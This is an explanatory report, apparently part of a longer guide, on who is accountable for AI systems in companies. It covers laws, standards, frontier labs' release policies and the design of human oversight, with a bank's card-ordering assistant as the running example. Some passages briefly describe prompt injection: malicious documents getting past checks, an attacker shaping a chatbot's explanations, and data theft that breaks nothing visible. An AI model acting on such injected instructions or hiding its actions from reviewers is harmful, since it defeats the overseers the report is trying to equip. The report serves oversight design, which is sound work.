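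People are most likely to disagree about the row for approving the release. The security chief is only consulted there, so the head of customer service can go ahead even if she objects. If the bank wants her to have a veto, it has to add one separately, because RACI has no letter for it. The bank could also consult more people, but a release that needs nine opinions will be slow, and afterwards all nine can say they only gave advice, which would recreate the problem of many hands.

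### What laws and standards require

Most of the relevant rules call for clear roles but don't require a named individual. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is a voluntary guide from 2023. Under its Govern 2 category, "appropriate teams and individuals are empowered, responsible, and trained" to manage AI risks, and under one of its subcategories, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment". The guide is right to include "empowered", since a duty is worth little without the power to carry it out, but a company could satisfy the guide by making a team responsible instead of a named person.

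ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for managing AI. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it conforms. The standard requires top management to make sure that "responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles are assigned and communicated". The controls listed in its annex include defining and allocating AI roles "according to the needs of the organization", which leaves the organisation to judge its own needs.

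The EU AI Act is binding but just as general. Article 17(1)(m) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have an "accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". Because this duty falls on providers, the bank would have it for a loan-scoring assistant it had turned into a high-risk system, but only from December 2027. Even then the Act would add little, because a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance counts as meeting this part of Article 17.

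NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy and health, places responsibility on *management bodies*, roughly boards and top executives. Under Article 20, they must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee them, and they "can be held liable for infringements". Their members must also take training. The directive doesn't single out AI, but an AI assistant that reads a hospital's email is part of the hospital's information systems. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and many missed the deadline. Banks follow a separate EU regulation, which gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for technology risk. Both laws make it hard for directors to claim that security was the IT department's responsibility, but neither specifies which director should look after the assistant.

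A White House memorandum of March 2024 required each US federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer, and the next administration's replacement, M-25-21 of April 2025, kept the post. The officer can waive a minimum safeguard for a high-impact AI system, but must put the reasons in writing, keep track of the waivers and report them to the White House budget office, so each waiver can be traced to one identifiable official.

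The most detailed allocation of duties is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter covers general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules (statement in Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Signing is voluntary. The Code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose rules on general-purpose models the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

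Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for risk into four roles. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles the risk. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing the risk, including the response to serious incidents, and delegate parts of this work to managers. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must not retaliate against employees who report risks to the authorities on reasonable grounds.

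The same reasoning made the head of customer service the bank's risk owner, but the Code adds an independent check. The executive who gains from a release has to manage its dangers, and a colleague who doesn't gain from it oversees this work. This seems a good design, but the Code presents it as one way to comply, and a company can choose another that suits its structure. Outsiders may not learn who holds which job. The company has to describe the allocation in its safety framework, but it need only publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

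### The Senior Managers Regime

British financial firms have been subject to a stricter system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, since 2016. It began when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers.

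A firm needs a regulator's approval before appointing someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or chief operations officer. Each of these managers has a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out the areas they personally manage, and the firm must update it when the job changes significantly. Larger firms also keep a map showing how the statements fit together, so that a regulator can look for gaps. After a failure, a manager will struggle to argue that a colleague was responsible for something listed in her own statement.

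To hold a manager liable for a breach, the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she failed to take *reasonable steps* to prevent or stop the breach. The law firm Doyle Clayton describes the test as objective, because it depends on what a reasonable senior manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done. A manager who fails it can face a large fine or a ban. Parliament originally passed a harsher version, in which managers would have had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but abandoned it before it took effect.

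Suppose the bank is British and its assistant leaks customers' account details. The FCA would probably start with the chief operations officer, if her statement of responsibilities covers technology. It could ask whether she knew what the assistant could access, whether she saw the test results, what she did about the known weakness and whether she checked that her staff had fixed it. If she had taken these steps and the attacker used a technique nobody had seen before, she would have a good defence, though the bank might still pay a penalty. The test concerns the choices she could control, so it fits the main reply to Matthias.

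The PRA has already used the regime to penalise an executive who relied too heavily on a supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by Sabis, another company in the same group, and the move went badly wrong. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that Sabis was ready to run the platform. The case didn't involve AI, but a manager who switches on an integrator's AI assistant because the integrator vouches for it would take much the same risk.

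UK regulators have decided to apply this system to AI without writing special rules. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reports that the regulators think the existing frameworks can cover AI, and that the FCA has promised examples of good and poor practice instead. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* adds that there will be no separate senior management function for AI. That seems right, because AI is spreading through every department of a bank, and a "senior manager for AI" would give all the other managers an excuse to stop thinking about it. The drawback is that one assistant can fall under several managers' statements. The regulators have said that the chief operations officer is responsible for technology systems and the chief risk officer for overall risk controls, and the head of retail banking will have a statement too.

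In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms consumers. Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms, quotes the FCA's David Geale from the committee's report as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for such harm. Aveni complains that managers are answerable under a standard the regulator hasn't finished explaining. Aveni has a commercial interest in this concern, but the complaint is fair, because a reasonable-steps test works best when everyone knows roughly what careful people do, and AI agents are too new for that to be known.

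Some in the industry also object that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA thinks it is reasonable to expect senior managers to understand it. Both sides have a point. Nobody can read a neural network's weights, but the chief operations officer can understand which records the assistant opens, how often it failed its tests and who can turn it off. If she can't find out even that, she shouldn't let the bank use it.

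Sheldon Mills leads an FCA review of AI in retail finance that began in January 2026. In a speech that Aveni also quotes, he asked what reasonable steps look like when a model updates every week. A possible answer is that the bank either tests every week or refuses weekly updates, though it would be harsh to blame a small lender's managers for failing to get a contract term that the supplier offers to no one.

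The regime is getting lighter. One of the changes that took effect in April 2026 gives firms more time to replace a senior manager who leaves unexpectedly. Firms previously had 12 weeks to apply for a replacement and receive approval. According to the FCA, they now have 12 weeks to apply, and the candidate can do the job until the regulator decides. The conduct rules for senior managers apply to the candidate during that time.

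It is hard to tell how much safer the regime has made anyone, because regulators changed much else after the financial crisis. The Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) says that people widely regard the regime as having improved the soundness of firms, but the Bank helps to run it. The regime does at least give an investigator a name and a written job description on the first day of an inquiry.

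### Who decides at the AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced models have written their own rules about who may release one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Company experts write a report on the risks of its models, and colleagues criticise it. The two then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The board hears about the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the board's members. These rules come from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

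GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes one exception. Anthropic might argue that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risk. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The exception makes sense because every company in a race can make the same argument.

The officer's broad written powers include approving releases, reviewing major contracts, interpreting the policy in doubtful cases and seeing that it gets enough resources. Because someone who both interprets and applies the rules needs oversight, staff can report breaches to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to at least one board member. When Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan in 2024, he was also its chief science officer. Thompson would value such a person's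 knowledge of the models but object to him judging his own department's products. Under the arrangement the EU Code offers as a model, an executive who runs research can own the risk, but a different executive has to monitor it.

Anthropic's procedure doesn't cover what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The chief executive can evidently announce a halt. In November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it was free to pause even where the policy didn't require it. A case in which an officer stopped a release that the chief executive wanted would be more informative about how such disagreements are resolved.

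Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. An appendix defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and gives that person the final decision on release and on accepting residual risk. A board committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). Few documents in this field are as clear about who may accept residual risk.

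OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European rules, is vaguer. Its section on responsibility makes one legal entity responsible for compliance in the United States and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible in the EU, where its directors oversee systemic risk. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail. The section doesn't identify the executive who owns the risk or the independent one who monitors it, the two posts that the EU Code separates most carefully.

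The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after one of its models, Astra, came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. Rewriting the rules after a near miss is sensible, but duties easily get lost during a reorganisation, so a company in this position should be able to show who took over each duty and on what date.

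Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds that its *safety case* (a written argument that the risks are acceptable) is adequate. The framework lists several councils that might review the company's plans, including an AGI Safety Council, but no individual who answers for the result. A council can bring more knowledge to a decision than one executive could, and it may better resist pressure from an impatient boss. But if the decision turns out badly, each member can say that the others agreed.

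### The dispute over security chiefs

In most companies, the chief information security officer (CISO) has the strongest claim to be in charge of security. Many CISOs think they will be blamed for AI failures they had no power to prevent. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) attributes the problem to AI risk having no clear owner. The fear has become more personal because US authorities have taken some security chiefs to court.

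Two surveys suggest that chief information security officers (CISOs) have reason to worry about being held accountable for breaches involving AI that they don't govern. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey by IANS, a research firm, and Artico Search, a recruiter, which asked 514 CISOs who has primary accountability for AI governance at their companies. The CISO has primary accountability at 26% of companies with revenue under $1 billion, but at only 7% of those with $10 billion or more, where the most common answer is a chief AI officer or head of AI. Between 15% and 19% of respondents, depending on company size, said that no single executive is accountable. Yet in a survey by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, 73% of organisations said that the CISO is ultimately accountable when a breach occurs.

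These figures come from different samples, and AI governance covers much more than security. Only 73 of the CISOs worked at the largest companies, so 7% is about five people. But together the surveys suggest that CISOs have an awkward job, in which they answer for security breaches while someone else decides how the company uses AI. Large companies may be adapting, since 65% of the biggest ones now have a head of AI security, though most of these people also hold another leadership job.

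Companies have responded partly by protecting their CISOs, with legal support and stricter procedures for disclosing incidents. Marshall Erwin, Fastly's CISO, thinks this can go too far. In *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (2026), he accepts that such protection has a place, but points out that it doesn't fix any systems or give a security team more resources. He wants boards to match a CISO's authority to their duties before an incident. After one, he thinks boards should ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with the risk and, if the company put off the work, who accepted the risk.

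Erwin's position fits the matrix for the bank's assistant. The security chief answers for testing the assistant and for telling the head of customer service what she found. The head of customer service answers for releasing it despite those findings, and her signature proves that she did. A legal shield shouldn't protect the security chief if she never ran the test. If she ran it, reported the weakness and was overruled, she shouldn't need a shield, though she may still want a lawyer because a signed form doesn't stop anyone from suing her.

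His evidence for the benefits is weaker than his argument. In Fastly's survey, half of the "AI-first" organisations lacked clear accountability structures, compared with 23% of the others, and 44% said attackers had directly exploited AI in their latest incident, compared with 6% of the others. But companies that use more AI have more AI to attack, so they would probably suffer more of these incidents even if their job descriptions assigned responsibility clearly. The survey also reports that 62% of respondents said sharing responsibility speeds up incident response, but this is their opinion rather than a measurement of response times.

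Opinions also differ on who should settle who owns each risk. Mark Weatherford of Nvidia argues that CISOs must clarify ownership and translate AI threats into business terms (Poireault, 2026, *AI Is Turning CISOs Into Business-Risk Translators*). A CISO can list the risks and follow up on those without an owner, but usually can't order the head of another department to accept one. If the department refuses, the risk tends to stay with whoever raised it. Only someone senior to both the CISO and the department head can settle the matter, which is why Erwin gives the job to the board.

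Matching authority to duty has limits. A CISO with a veto over every AI project could stop the head of customer service from releasing an assistant that leaks data, but she would also answer for every project she let through, including those she had only ten minutes to review. The board also cannot give her authority over the company that trained the model. For risks that come from how the model was trained, the board can at most give her the power to keep the model away from anything valuable, and it is fair to judge her on how she uses that power.

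## How the human overseer's role is designed and assigned

The risk owner and the security chief decide whether the bank's assistant may run and with what permissions. Once it is running, someone has to check what it does. At the clinic this was the receptionist, who could stop any outgoing message but may have had only four seconds for each one. Her employer could still truthfully claim that a person checked every email. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about an AI system once somebody oversees it. How much an overseer can prevent depends on when she sees an action, what she can learn about it and what she is allowed to do about it.

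### Before, during or after the action

Suppose the bank's assistant takes 6,000 actions a day. Most are balance look-ups, and 400 are orders for replacement cards.

The bank could have a person approve every action before it happens, an arrangement known as *human in the loop*. At one minute each, the approvals would take 100 hours a day, or about 14 employees working seven hours each, and customers would have to wait to see their own balances. But the approvals would give the bank a chance to prevent harm that nobody can undo, such as showing someone's account to a stranger. When an AI agent takes dozens of steps to fulfil one request, approving every step soon becomes impractical.

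With a *human on the loop*, the assistant acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. One person can watch many chats, but a week has 168 hours, so the bank needs about five employees on 35-hour contracts to have someone watching at all times. Watching prevents harm only if some time passes between the action and the harm. If the bank prints new cards at six in the evening, the watcher can cancel a suspicious order placed at noon, but she can do nothing about a balance that the assistant has already revealed. The bank can give her more time by holding every card order for a few hours, which few customers would notice.

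Reviewing a sample of actions afterwards takes the least staff time. If someone checks a random 2% of a day's 6,000 actions, at three minutes each, the work takes six hours. The review cannot prevent the harms it finds, but it can prevent repeats. An attack that succeeds once, such as a single theft, has a 2% chance of landing in the sample, so the reviewer will almost certainly miss it. If an attack exploits a persistent fault and succeeds 50 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one case is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so a reviewer who can recognise the attack will probably find it.

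The bank would do best to combine these. It could sample the balance look-ups, hold ordinary card orders while someone watches, and require approval for any card going to an address that changed in the past month. If there are 40 of those a day and each takes five minutes to check, the approvals would take three hours and twenty minutes instead of 100 hours. Walter also counts adjusting a system's risk settings as oversight. During an attack, for example, the overseer could require approval for all 400 card orders.

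### Principle 4 of the ETSI standard

ETSI covers the overseer's role under Principle 4, "Enable human responsibility for AI systems". Only one of its five provisions is compulsory.

Provision 5.1.4-1 recommends that developers or system operators design systems with the means for human oversight and maintain those means. The recommendation matters most at the start, because a pause before each card order is easy to add while engineers are designing the ordering process and much harder once other software relies on instant orders.

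Under 5.1.4-2, developers should make outputs easy to assess for the people responsible for them, for example by making the outputs explainable. An overseer doesn't necessarily need to know how the model works. To judge a card order, she mostly needs the old address, the new address and the date of the change.

Provision 5.1.4-3 uses "shall", which makes it mandatory. Where a company relies on human oversight as a *risk control*, a way to reduce a risk, developers or operators must "design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures to reduce the risk through such oversight".

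The remaining two provisions have less to do with watching the system. Developers should verify that they have built in the security controls the data custodian specified (5.1.4-4). If the bank wants chat transcripts deleted after 90 days, the integrator should check that this happens. Developers and operators should also tell end-users which uses they prohibit (5.1.4-5). The bank could tell its loan officers not to paste applicants' files into the card assistant, which might also help it argue that it never turned the assistant into a high-risk system.

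### What the one "shall" changes

Under 5.1.4-3, the bank or the integrator has to produce something an auditor can examine, such as the screen the reviewer uses, the rule that selects orders for her, and evidence that both help her catch bad orders. It is not enough for the bank to write "a member of staff reviews unusual orders" in its list of risks. Since the duty includes maintenance, someone also has to check that the rule still works after the supplier replaces the model.

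The duty applies only to a company that relies on oversight. A company that never lists a human check as a control need not provide one, because 5.1.4-1 is a recommendation. This could give companies a reason to leave human checks out of the risk register, but they would then need another control or have to accept the risk openly. That seems reasonable, since the worst outcome is a check that exists only on paper and leads everyone to skip the alternatives.

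The provision covers technical measures, so a bank could build a well-designed review screen and still give the reviewer only four seconds per order. Verifying the arrangement under a normal day's workload would reveal this problem, but the provision doesn't require a realistic workload. The "and/or" between developers and operators also lets the integrator assume that the bank is testing the reviewer while the bank assumes that the integrator has tested the screen.

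Two other provisions in the standard help. Provision 5.1.1-1.1 requires companies to tailor AI security training to each person's role, so the bank has to teach its reviewer about the attacks she is supposed to catch. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires companies to assess the security risks of any new or changed setting. At the clinic, someone turned off the approval step for attachments because it was slowing everyone down. The standard would still have allowed this, but the clinic would first have had to consider what the step was preventing.

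### ETSI's worked cases

In a companion guide, TR 104 128, ETSI (2025) illustrates each provision with imagined companies. Most of these examples come from Sotiropoulos's earlier *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned. Companies may meet the provisions in other ways.

One company lets its chatbot schedule appointments and order office supplies. The guide rates the impact of a mistake as low to moderate, so the chatbot acts alone and staff can override it by cancelling the appointment or order. The company also wants the chatbot to offer customers personalised packages. Because the legal and reputational risks are high, an operator must review and approve each package before it goes out.

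Sorting actions by impact is sensible, but for security the company should also consider whether it can undo them. An override is useless once an email has delivered forty patients' records to a stranger. Overrides also depend on someone noticing the problem. Staff will probably notice a fake order for 500 office chairs, but they may miss a fake appointment that an attacker uses to enter the building.

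The guide also warns companies against overburdening reviewers and recommends interfaces that encourage rigorous assessment and don't "condition them to simply click an approve button". It doesn't describe such an interface in detail. The bank's screen might show the two addresses side by side, have no default answer, and prompt the reviewer to choose a reason when she approves a risky order. It should also have no button for approving a whole page at once.

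In one case, a chatbot decides how urgently to handle people's requests, and reviewers see a summary of its reasoning, including the key things the user typed, before they adjust or confirm the decision. In another, a fraud team gets suspicious transactions ranked by risk, with the features that most influenced each score. These aids save time and are probably worth having for catching ordinary mistakes. But a summary written by the chatbot is poor evidence when prompt injection is possible, because an attacker who controls the chatbot's actions may also control its explanation. The reviewer needs some information that never passed through the model, such as an address from the bank's own records.

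Companies should measure their overseers too, according to the guide. In its example of a chatbot that screens job applicants, the company regularly samples the candidates the AI flagged as unsuitable and checks whether staff were right to confirm or override the decision. It then uses any patterns in the mistakes to improve the training, the guidelines or the AI's criteria. This sample finds good candidates whom the company rejected, but it would miss bad ones who passed the screening. In security, wrongly letting something through does more harm, so the bank should sample approved orders as well. "Regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. For a small organisation releasing an open model, the guide describes the measurement as "nice to have".

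Sotiropoulos connects these designs to data protection law. Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, as it stood when he wrote, gave people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. He therefore asks for "meaningful human decision-making" rather than passive acceptance. If an employee approves everything, the decisions are in effect automated, even if the company's process assigns them to a person.

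### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the matter between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the company that uses it. Article 14 is addressed to the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the means into the product, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five abilities that the people assigned to oversight must have, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

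1. They can understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong.
2. They can stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.
3. They can interpret the output correctly.
4. They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces.
5. They can intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state.

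Suppose the bank does turn its assistant into a tool for scoring loan applicants, and so becomes the provider. The loan officer who oversees it would need to know, for instance, that its scores are unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country. She would also need to be able to grant a loan despite a low score. If she stopped the tool at midday, a safe state would mean that unfinished applications went to her colleagues, since rejecting them automatically would harm the applicants.

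Staying aware of automation bias is the least demanding of the five requirements. A provider could arguably satisfy it with an on-screen warning, and a person who knows about the bias can still have it. Experiments are needed to measure how often overseers catch errors.

Article 26(2), as published in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes closer to identifying an individual than anything in the ETSI standard, because the overseer must be a human being rather than a unit such as the lending department. It should also rule out appointing an officer whose manager quietly reverses her overrides, because she lacks authority, or one who must clear 300 files a day, because she lacks support. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff,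 and neither it nor Article 14 sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per decision.

If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The overseer will often be the first to suspect such a risk. If she can only override single decisions, the system keeps running until her concern reaches someone with the authority to stop it.

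Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The provider of a high-risk system must supply human oversight. A bank therefore couldn't keep its lending system out of the category by having a loan officer sign each decision.

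*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* presents effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess. An inspector can quickly check that a stop button exists, but finding out whether a tired officer would press it requires testing the officer, the screen and the workload together. Under the amended Act, the Commission is to issue guidelines on rules including Articles 14 and 26, and guidance on caseloads would be especially useful.

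### Two people for a face match

The Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

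How much the second check helps depends on whether the two people work "separately". If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second person can see the first one's answer and usually goes along with it, the rate stays close to one in ten, and the deployer pays for a second person who prevents few errors. Even people who work apart tend to make the same mistake when they look at the same blurred picture.

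The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers a second check disproportionate. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of these systems, so this exception could cover much of what happens in practice. A weaker duty still applies to systems that search for people in recorded material. Under Article 26(10), police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on such a system's output.

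### When these duties begin

None of these duties under Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. The European Union's July amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set their start dates at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 25 begins on the same dates.

If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the rules begin to apply, the rules cover it only once someone significantly changes its design. A bank that launched its loan tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without a duty under the Act to give the loan officer any authority or support. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

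Until then, the Act's main requirement concerning the people who operate AI is its rule on AI literacy. The amendments softened that rule, so companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. Before December 2027, a bank will create a post for a competent overseer only if it chooses to or if another law or a contract requires it.

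### A workable post

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, argues that the human in the loop needs a real job. The standards and the Act suggest most of what that job requires. The overseer needs information about the action and the system, enough time to use it, and authority to stop things. She also needs protection when she uses that authority and a deputy for when she is away. Principle 4 and Article 26 give little attention to protection or deputies, although "support" could include both.

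The bank could apply this to a single role, the order reviewer for its card assistant. The reviewer approves the 40 daily orders for cards going to a recently changed address.

For each order, the overseer sees the customer's old and new addresses, the date of the change and how the customer proved who they were, all from the bank's own records. She can open the full chat and any file the customer uploaded, including text invisible on the page. The security chief tells her about known weaknesses, such as the malicious documents that still get through one time in 200, and the engineering lead tells her when the model changes.

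The reviewer's 40 orders take a little over three hours, and she has five hours a day for them, which is enough for 60. Any beyond that wait until the next day, so some customers will get their cards late. The head of customer service has to accept this in writing beforehand, because otherwise somebody will ask the reviewer to speed up on the first busy day.

The overseer can reject any order and switch off card ordering without asking anyone. To switch it back on, the head of customer service, who is the risk owner, must sign a decision after hearing from the security chief. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a delay in stopping could send dozens of cards to a thief, while an unnecessary stop means an afternoon of phone calls for the bank.

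The reviewer needs protection because everyone sees an unnecessary stop, while few people notice one that prevented a theft. If she worries about her appraisal, she will learn to let things through. The bank can put in writing that a stop made in good faith never counts against her, even if it proves mistaken. For this part of her work, she could report to the security chief, who isn't responsible for shortening the queue. ETSI recommends encouraging staff to report security risks, and its guide suggests an anonymous channel for a fraud team, but halting a service takes more courage than reporting a concern to someone else.

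Her deputy has the same training, screen and powers, and does the job one day a week to stay in practice. At night, and whenever both are away, orders to new addresses wait. If the bank let the assistant send them after a few hours without an answer, an attacker would only need to place orders on a Friday evening.

The bank also has to test whether the overseer catches bad orders. The security team could slip ten fake orders a month into the queue. She would know about the tests but not which orders were fake. Ten tests are too few to estimate her miss rate precisely. If she misses three, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If she misses 36 of 120 over a year, the range narrows to roughly 22% to 39%, and the bank would know that it should not rely on her check alone. It would then have to improve the screen, reduce the number of orders or take away the assistant's power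 to send cards to new addresses.

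## How well human overseers catch errors

The bank's fake card orders are a small version of a common experiment, in which researchers plant errors in an AI system's output and count how many of the errors people correct. People miss many of them, even with training and experience, though results vary with the task and probably with how much the person has at stake.

### Doctors with a mistaken adviser

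Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

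Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got unaltered advice, so the errors probably lowered scores by more than this on the other three.

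All 44 participants in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. This suggests that the awareness of automation bias that the EU AI Act calls for doesn't offer much protection. The trial was limited because it had no group working without AI, used written cases instead of real patients, and tested an AI adviser that was wrong half the time, which a hospital would be unlikely to buy.

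*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made participants far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice lowered their accuracy below the baseline. A system can therefore be worth using even if its overseers rarely catch its errors. If the AI is right about 99 patients in 100, its advice may help the doctor with 99 diagnoses and mislead them on one. Rare errors matter more in security, because an attacker who finds one can exploit it repeatedly.

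Some studies find no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. These workers try to finish as many jobs as they can, and they had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, supports this. The researchers could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, so the physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot. But this is weak evidence of whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

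Lack of motivation probably explains some of the bias, but it explains the errors of Dratsch's radiologists less well. They were experts doing something close to their ordinary job, and even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

### Developers and their coding agents

Software development is closer to the bank's problem, because a developer who accepts bad code from an AI may be letting in an attacker. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports on 44 professional developers who did security programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. None produced a fully secure program either way. They knew the researchers would evaluate security, yet only a few considered it when working with Copilot, and many didn't realise their finished code was insecure.

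Since everybody failed, this result can't show whether Copilot made the code better or worse. But it undermines the idea that a human reviewer supplies the security knowledge that the AI lacks. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants in 14 coding sessions caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One saw at once that the AI's code let any user change another user's profile. The other asked the AI whether it had further security concerns, a quick question that any of the remaining 12 could also have asked.

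People catch errors much better when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Each participant saw correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, and code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, sometimes because they ran only generic checks and sometimes because they misread evidence of the defect. In an earlier round of interviews, one user admitted to not looking through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". A prompt injection that copies customer records needn't break anything, so the person overseeing the assistant may not notice it.

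These were short tasks with planted defects, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most experiments on oversight for using artificial checking tasks. Data from real work is scarcer. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These rates are low partly because the agents also corrected themselves and each other, often before the person had a chance to act.

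### What approval prompts show

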